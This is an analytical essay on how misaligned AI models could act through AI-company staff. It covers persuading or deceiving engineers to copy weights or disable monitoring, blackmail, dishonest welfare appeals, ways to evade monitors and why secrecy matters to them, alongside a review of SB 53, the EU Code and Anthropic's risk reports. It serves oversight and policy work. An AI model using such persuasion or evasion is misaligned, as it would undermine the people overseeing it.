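Some of these rules depend on colleagues noticing when someone may be acting for a model. If a company treated arguing for the model's interests or opposing the company's safety decisions as obvious signs of influence, it would silence people who hold such views sincerely and would probably become less secure.

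Concern for a model's welfare can be reasonable. Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally. It had an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, and a clinical psychiatrist assess Mythos Preview, and it still noted some areas of concern. An employee who worries about how the company treats its models is therefore raising a question the company has raised publicly. If models can suffer, the harm could be very large because companies run so many copies of them. People who work with a model every day may be the first to see evidence of that suffering.

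A misaligned model would also benefit from making this argument, and a model's descriptions of its own feelings may only reflect its training. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that a model could use welfare arguments dishonestly, but they take no position on whether those arguments are correct. The benefit to the model doesn't make an argument false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence beyond the model's own statements, such as studies of its internal workings. A company can ask for such evidence without investigating why an employee cares.

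Treating beliefs as warning signs would also catch very few influenced employees. Suppose that 30 of 200 people with access to weights have sincere concerns about model welfare, and that a model has influenced one more. A rule that flags everyone who voices such concerns would flag 31 people, 30 of them wrongly. Staff would learn to keep quiet, and the influenced employee would have the strongest reason to do so. A model might also get an engineer who distrusts it flagged by filling her chat history with talk of its suffering.

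Punishing dissent about safety is even riskier, because dissenters may be the people most likely to expose a misaligned model. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 shows how hard such disputes are to judge from outside. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Nobody has suggested that a model influenced any of the three. But if OpenAI had a rule against "influenced" dissent, staff might reasonably fear that managers would use it in the next dispute.

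California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, and from adopting rules or contracts that prevent such reports. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

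Protection under the Act does not depend on where an employee got her information. Someone who learned of a real danger from a model, as Jenny did from Atlas in Anthropic's simulation, could therefore qualify for protection if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Suspending her access because she reported the danger could count as retaliation. If she shows that her report contributed to the suspension, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have suspended her anyway. This will be easier to prove if the company records what people did rather than what they seemed to believe.

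However, SB 53 may not protect an engineer who has no responsibility for safety risks, though other California law protects employees who report legal violations. The Act does not include journalists or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. Model suffering also falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A company that wants to hear concerns about model welfare therefore needs its own policy to protect the people who raise them.

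The company can avoid much of the problem by judging what an employee does or asks for. She is free to argue that a model deserves better treatment, circulate a paper about it, request a review, or report the company to the attorney general. She may not copy the weights, change training data or exempt a machine from monitoring on her own, whether her motive is compassion, fear or money. If she asks for an exception, people who have not discussed it with the model should decide. Sometimes they can meet her concern safely. For example, if she fears the company will delete a retired model, it could agree to keep the weights in secure storage.

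Rules about actions can also make it easier to add caution than to reduce it. One employee could be allowed to pause a training run for a day, while loosening a safeguard would require two employees. Employees who dissent about safety mostly want more caution, so these rules would rarely obstruct them. A pause can still help a misaligned model, for instance by delaying work on a safer successor, so a second person should confirm any long pause.

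This approach works badly when people have the ordinary authority to make the harmful decision. If a model spends months convincing a team that careful testing is excessive, and the team adopts weaker tests through the proper procedure, nobody has broken a rule. Dassanayake and colleagues think such changes in values are much harder to reverse than technical faults. The rule on evidence offers some protection, because the case for weaker tests would still need support that the model did not write.

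Rules about actions will also sometimes forbid something that is right. An employee may have good evidence of serious wrongdoing, find that her superiors won't listen, and have no legal protection for going further. Blake Lemoine believed he was in roughly that position. A company can make such cases rarer by promising that someone with the authority to act will answer every serious concern in writing by a fixed date, and by letting the employee appeal to the board if the answer is no.

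## Reviewing what companies report and what the law requires

Reviewers outside an AI company learn about its working rules mostly from documents the company has written. The law now requires some of these documents. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing and following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.

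### What the laws require on internal use

Delaney and colleagues describe the two American laws as substantially identical. Both require large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This includes the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. When a developer decides to use a model extensively in-house, it must also review whether its safeguards are adequate.

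| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must assess | Catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | Systemic risks from the model, with a detailed justification for accepting them |
| What it must describe | How it assesses and manages that risk | Its security measures and how it uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
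| How often | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A report by the time of release, then usually every six months for its most capable models |
| Who sees it | The public sees the framework, with redactions; the state receives the summaries | The European AI Office |

A model can become available inside a company and be announced between two quarterly summaries. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for about six weeks before its announcement. If a company sent a summary the day before such a model became available internally, the next would not be due until about seven weeks after the announcement.

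The American laws set no minimum standard for the framework, but a company must follow whatever it publishes. A company could therefore comply without ever mentioning influence over staff, as long as it keeps the promises it does make.

It is less clear whether the European rules cover internal use. The AI Act does not explicitly settle the question, but the Code defines "use" to include use by the company itself. Coverage is least clear for a model that is never released, because the Code ties the main report to release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

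Little of this information reaches the public. California exempts the summaries of internal risk from public records requests. Anthropic writes in its February 2026 Risk Report that it addresses legal requirements beyond that report in separate documents. A company whose public report doesn't mention staff may therefore still have told the state about them.

### Whether the laws cover influence over staff

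None of these provisions on internal use explicitly mentions influence over staff, but several cover part of it. A model that persuades an administrator to exempt a machine from monitoring has circumvented oversight, so the American laws probably require a company to consider this risk if the result could be catastrophic.

SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. One kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that lied to the administrator might well meet this definition, but one that offered a bribe or made a sincere appeal about its own suffering might not, because neither is necessarily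 deceptive. If the administrator believes the lie, the company may never learn that it has an incident to report.

Signatories of the EU Code must also protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". This usefully treats the model as a kind of insider. But it describes a model that copies its own weights or commits the sabotage itself, so a company could restrict its models and vet its staff without assessing how the models might influence the staff.

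A conscientious company could use these texts to justify a section on influence over staff, but they don't clearly require one, so a less conscientious company could leave it out.

### Thresholds for manipulation

Some safety frameworks set a level of manipulative ability at which a company must take extra precautions. These levels mostly concern influence over the public, and a model below them could still be dangerous to a company's staff.

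Signatories of the EU Code must always assess four risks. One is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A few hundred employees are not a large population. A chief executive who approves releases is clearly a high-stakes decision-maker, but a security engineer who can exempt a machine from monitoring may not look like one. Loss of control, another of the four, may fit better because it concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In either case, each signatory sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk.

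Google DeepMind added a manipulation level to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A handful of manipulated employees could cause harm on that scale, so the definition does not exclude them. However, "systematically" suggests an effect across many people, and the framework lists manipulation under misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. The framework deals with misaligned models separately.

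A test that measures average effects could miss the danger. Suppose a model's urging leads two in every thousand people to break an important rule and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is tiny, and a study of a thousand people could easily miss it. But if the model urged 200 well-placed employees to break the rule, and they were equally susceptible and responded independently, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of them would do so.

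OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion too. Its most serious risk level was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. A misaligned model needs to convince only one well-placed person, so a warning at this level would have come far too late to protect staff. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under the framework.

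A threshold for staff should start from a particular harmful action and the number of people who can take it. If 20 administrators can switch off monitoring, and the company will accept a 1% chance that the model influences any of them, each administrator's chance of being influenced must be no higher than about 1 in 2,000. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 9,200 trials with suitable stand-ins for the administrators, with no one influenced in any trial. A company that can't run that many should treat the threshold as crossed and rely on safeguards.

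### A template with two kinds of threat

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the template by Delaney and colleagues in April 2026. It gives companies a common format for reporting on internal use under all three sets of rules. It is organised around an idea from criminal investigation, that someone who causes deliberate harm needs the means, a motive and an opportunity.

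The template applies these three factors to two threats, a misbehaving model and a malicious insider. The first two columns below give examples of the evidence it calls for. The last column is a suggested addition for influenced employees.

| | Misbehaving model | Malicious insider | Model acting through an employee (suggested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at research, hacking and persuasion | Help the insider gets from internal models, compared with public ones | What the model can get stand-ins to do, and what each access tier can do |
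| Motive | Behaviour when the model seems to be unobserved; past misbehaviour | Vetting, security violations and numbers of staff flagged | Whether the model tries to influence staff without instructions |
| Opportunity | The model's permissions, and the monitoring of its actions | Number of people in each access tier; defences against social engineering | Which tiers use the model, what it knows about them and what they accept unchecked |

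Without the last column, a company can answer every question truthfully and still miss the danger. For example, a model might be very persuasive and have a harmful aim, but have no permission to copy weights. The company reports that the model lacks the opportunity. It also reports that an engineer who can copy weights lacks a motive, because the engineer has passed every check. Each threat seems to lack one of the three things it needs. But the model can give the engineer a motive to copy the weights, and so gain the opportunity it lacked. It can also deceive the engineer about what a command does, in which case the engineer doesn't need a motive.

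The template already has most of what is needed to close this gap. Delaney and colleagues list persuasion among the model's means, particularly the ability to shift people's judgment on safety decisions. They want companies to describe how AI contributes to decisions on training runs, computing resources and releases. Under insider threats, they ask whether staff are trained to recognise coercion, and whether people who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. A company could close much of the gap by making clear that a model, as well as a person, may target staff.

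A company's report would also need to bring together the evidence on influenced employees. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending the insider section to regulators as a confidential annex, because details of vetting and monitoring could help a thief. This is sensible, but persuasion tests could then end up in a public summary while the number of people with access to weights appears only in the annex, and different teams might write the two parts. To avoid this, a company could put the full analysis in the annex and publish its conclusion with a brief explanation.

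The template's rules on when to report need a similar change. Companies would update their safety case within 14 days if its argument no longer held, and otherwise report every quarter. Adding one new tool would not bring a system into scope. This exemption is reasonable for a calculator, but much less so for a tool that lets the model remember employees for months or message them unprompted.

The template also concentrates on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the company has released. Comparison with public models works well for weapons advice, because an insider gains little from an internal model that gives the same advice. It is less useful for assessing influence, because that danger depends on whom the model talks to. A released model may be harmless to most customers but dangerous in daily conversation with the people who guard its weights. A company should therefore update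 its analysis when a group of staff gains new permissions, even if the model stays the same.

### Social engineering in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's February report describes eight pathways through which sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 could make a later catastrophe more likely. Social engineering contributes to two of them. In one, the model sabotages a few important safety experiments and might persuade staff that any suspicious signs are expected. In the other, it plants weaknesses in code for future models to exploit, and might give engineers an innocent explanation for code that looks wrong.

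In both pathways, the model does the damage itself, rather than through an employee, and then talks to staff to hide it.

This omission can make some of the other pathways look harder than they are. Anthropic rates escape by copying weights as highly complex, partly because the model would need considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems. An engineer with access to the weights already has much of that knowledge. Anthropic also excludes such engineers from the people its weight security is meant to stop. A model that gained an engineer's help would avoid much of the difficulty, and the security standard would offer no assurance against that engineer.

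In another pathway Anthropic considers, a model shapes the information reaching important officials to influence what a government does. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that governments use its models in more limited ways than it does. By the same reasoning, the risk should be greater at Anthropic, but none of the eight pathways covers gradual influence over the company's own leaders. Such a pathway would fit the report's definition of sabotage, which includes manipulating an organisation's decision-making.

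Anthropic's April update on Claude Mythos Preview repeats the two references to social engineering almost word for word. It drops the government pathway because the model was not on general release, so none of the six remaining pathways focuses on influence over decision-makers. The update mentions blackmail only when discussing where misaligned behaviour comes from, and none of the pathways covers blackmail of an employee. Anthropic believes that blackmail by Claude models in simulations originates in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

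Both documents have a short section on other pathways (2.6.9 in February, 8.7 in April), but neither section names influence over staff. Anthropic accepts that its list is incomplete but claims that the listed pathways, together with others that share their risk factors and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the risk. It corrected the April update three days after publication, but none of the changes it listed concerned the pathways.

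That claim covers influence over staff only if the same safeguards would work against it. One of them, evidence about the model's aims, would work because a model with no harmful aims has no reason to recruit an employee. Anthropic relies on this evidence in every pathway.

Monitoring is much less likely to help against a model's influence on staff. Anthropic concluded in April that checks on the model's past activity would probably produce evidence of egregious behaviour, but it made an exception for "threats that don't require malign code", and a model can persuade an engineer without any code.

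The monitoring also concentrates on agents. It covers most activity in the most common agent tools, but the only routine coverage Anthropic lists for ordinary conversations without tool use is a sample of 0.02% of all traffic. If a model spread its persuasion over 50 such conversations, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. This coverage makes sense for a system built to catch harmful actions, but it gives little reason to expect that the company would notice an employee slowly changing their mind.

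### Staff as both target and safeguard

Anthropic's safeguards include informal monitoring, in which staff report strange behaviour they notice. In the February report, the company expects this to be especially effective against targeted sabotage of safety research, because researchers usually watch the model work on the most important tasks.

But this is also one of the two pathways in which the model might use social engineering. The model would be trying to reassure the same researcher who should raise the alarm, so one successful lie could both hide the sabotage and disable a safeguard.

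Suppose, for illustration, that users report 80% of suspicious actions and an automatic monitor catches 80%. If the two miss things independently, 4% of suspicious actions escape both. If the model can always satisfy the user with an innocent explanation, 20% escape, five times as many. More could escape if the people who investigate the monitor's alerts first ask the user whether the behaviour was expected. The same problem arises in any safety case that multiplies the failure rates of safeguards that depend on the same person.

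Anthropic argues that it doesn't need to catch every attempt, because catching even a small share would lead it to look for the rest. This is a good argument if the person who sees the first attempt recognises it, but if that person accepts the model's explanation, nobody will look for the others.

The appendix to the February report contains evidence that staff attention is limited. Claude Code usually asks users to approve any command that isn't on their own list of permitted commands. Anthropic found this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thinks this is likely because almost every command is harmless, so users stop being careful. Most users also let the agent change code without asking. Staff are most inclined to report problems in their first few days with a new model, so they may become less vigilant as they use it more.

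Anthropic could reply that it has other protections. In February, a second Claude model checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It caught 91% of the attacks in a set of 187 artificial examples. Its judgment does not depend on whether the user suspects anything.

The April update describes a METR staff member's attempts to defeat the monitor. The version from early in the model's internal use could largely withstand only half of the moderately difficult strategies, while its replacement could withstand about three-quarters. The best strategy got past both versions almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find that strategy without help, and acknowledges that its monitoring relies significantly on secrecy.

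An influenced employee could provide that help. Anthropic removed details of the monitor's weaknesses from the public version but made the removed text available to its technical employees. This is reasonable, because staff can't criticise a safety argument they aren't allowed to read. But it also means many people could tell the model how to avoid detection, perhaps by pasting the document into a conversation to ask for a summary. Anthropic considers whether a hostile person or an earlier model might plant such information in the training data, and thinks it very unlikely. A company should also consider the simpler possibility that an employee shares the information with the model directly, and keep such documents where its models can't read them.

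Both reports also contain an untested claim about persuasion. Anthropic writes that it expects investigators to catch blatant misbehaviour and that the model would fail to justify it convincingly. This is an inability argument about influence over staff, although Anthropic doesn't present it as one. The expectation may be right for blatant misbehaviour, but current models argue well enough in text that a reviewer should not accept it without a test.

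A company could directly measure how much the model's influence on staff weakens them as a safeguard. It could plant harmless but suspicious changes in real work and have the model attach an innocent explanation to half of them. If staff report 60% of the unexplained changes and 20% of the explained ones, the safety case should use 20% as the detection rate. For each pathway, the company should also name at least one safeguard that would still work if the user believed everything the model said.

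### What outside reviews and newer reports add

An outside review can correct a company's account, but it does not automatically fill in what the company left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report, which was nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February Risk Report. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though further analysis would help in some places. This is a good reason to trust Anthropic's description of its evidence, but citing the review as approval of an argument about influenced employees would be a mistake, because Anthropic had not made one.

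Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) first presented this kind of assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they published alongside an internal review and a review by METR. The report found strong reassurance against harm that would require long, reliable and concealed work by the model, but less reassurance against harm from one-off actions. Influence over staff can take either form. A model could spend months winning an engineer's loyalty, with many chances to make a mistake, or it could misdescribe a single change to a tired reviewer, which would only have to work once.

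In September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it now judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests, and referred to its August Risk Report. This matters for staff because evidence about a model's aims is the safeguard that applies best to the risk of influence. If that evidence is weaker, the company needs to rely more on safeguards that don't depend on the model's good behaviour.

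The 186-page August report describes Anthropic's position on 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5, so it was out of date in one important respect when it appeared in mid-August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of the new information alarming but thought better of Anthropic for disclosing it, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst. That is a fair way to read any voluntary report. Companies that disclose problems give reviewers more to criticise, and a reviewer should not prefer a competitor merely because it has published less.

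OpenAI and Google DeepMind also distinguish between threats from people and threats from models. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 framework as saying that safeguards must withstand both malicious actors, inside or outside the company, and misaligned models. An employee who acts in good faith on a model's false account fits neither category. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use that involves tools would not, as described, cover conversations without them. Google DeepMind's framework proposes safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. The company could count influence over staff among these uses, and a reviewer should ask whether it does.

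A simulation by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues is a useful test for all three companies' reports. In it, an agent that could not contact outsiders coached a junior researcher to make the disclosure. A reviewer can imagine the same case with a bad cause instead of a good one, and check which of each company's safeguards would have stopped the agent.

### Questions for a reviewer

Delaney and colleagues want companies that leave out any evidence on the template's list to explain why, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the omission was deliberate. The same standard is reasonable for reporting on models' influence over staff.

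| Question for the company | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Who could cause or permit each listed harm, and which versions of the model do they use? | A total headcount or a list of job titles |
| What could the model achieve through one of these people that it cannot do itself? | "The model has no permission to do that" |
| Has anyone tested whether the model can get similar people to take that action? | A test of opinions, or an untested belief that staff would see through it |
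| Which safeguards would still work if the user believed the model? | Only safeguards that need the user to notice or report something |
| How much ordinary conversation do you monitor, and for what? | A figure that covers only code and agents |
| Which outsider examined the risk of influence over staff? | A general endorsement that never mentions staff |
| What would make you update this analysis? | Only the arrival of a more capable model |
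| If you left this risk out, why? | "The listed pathways cover most of the risk", with no explanation of how |
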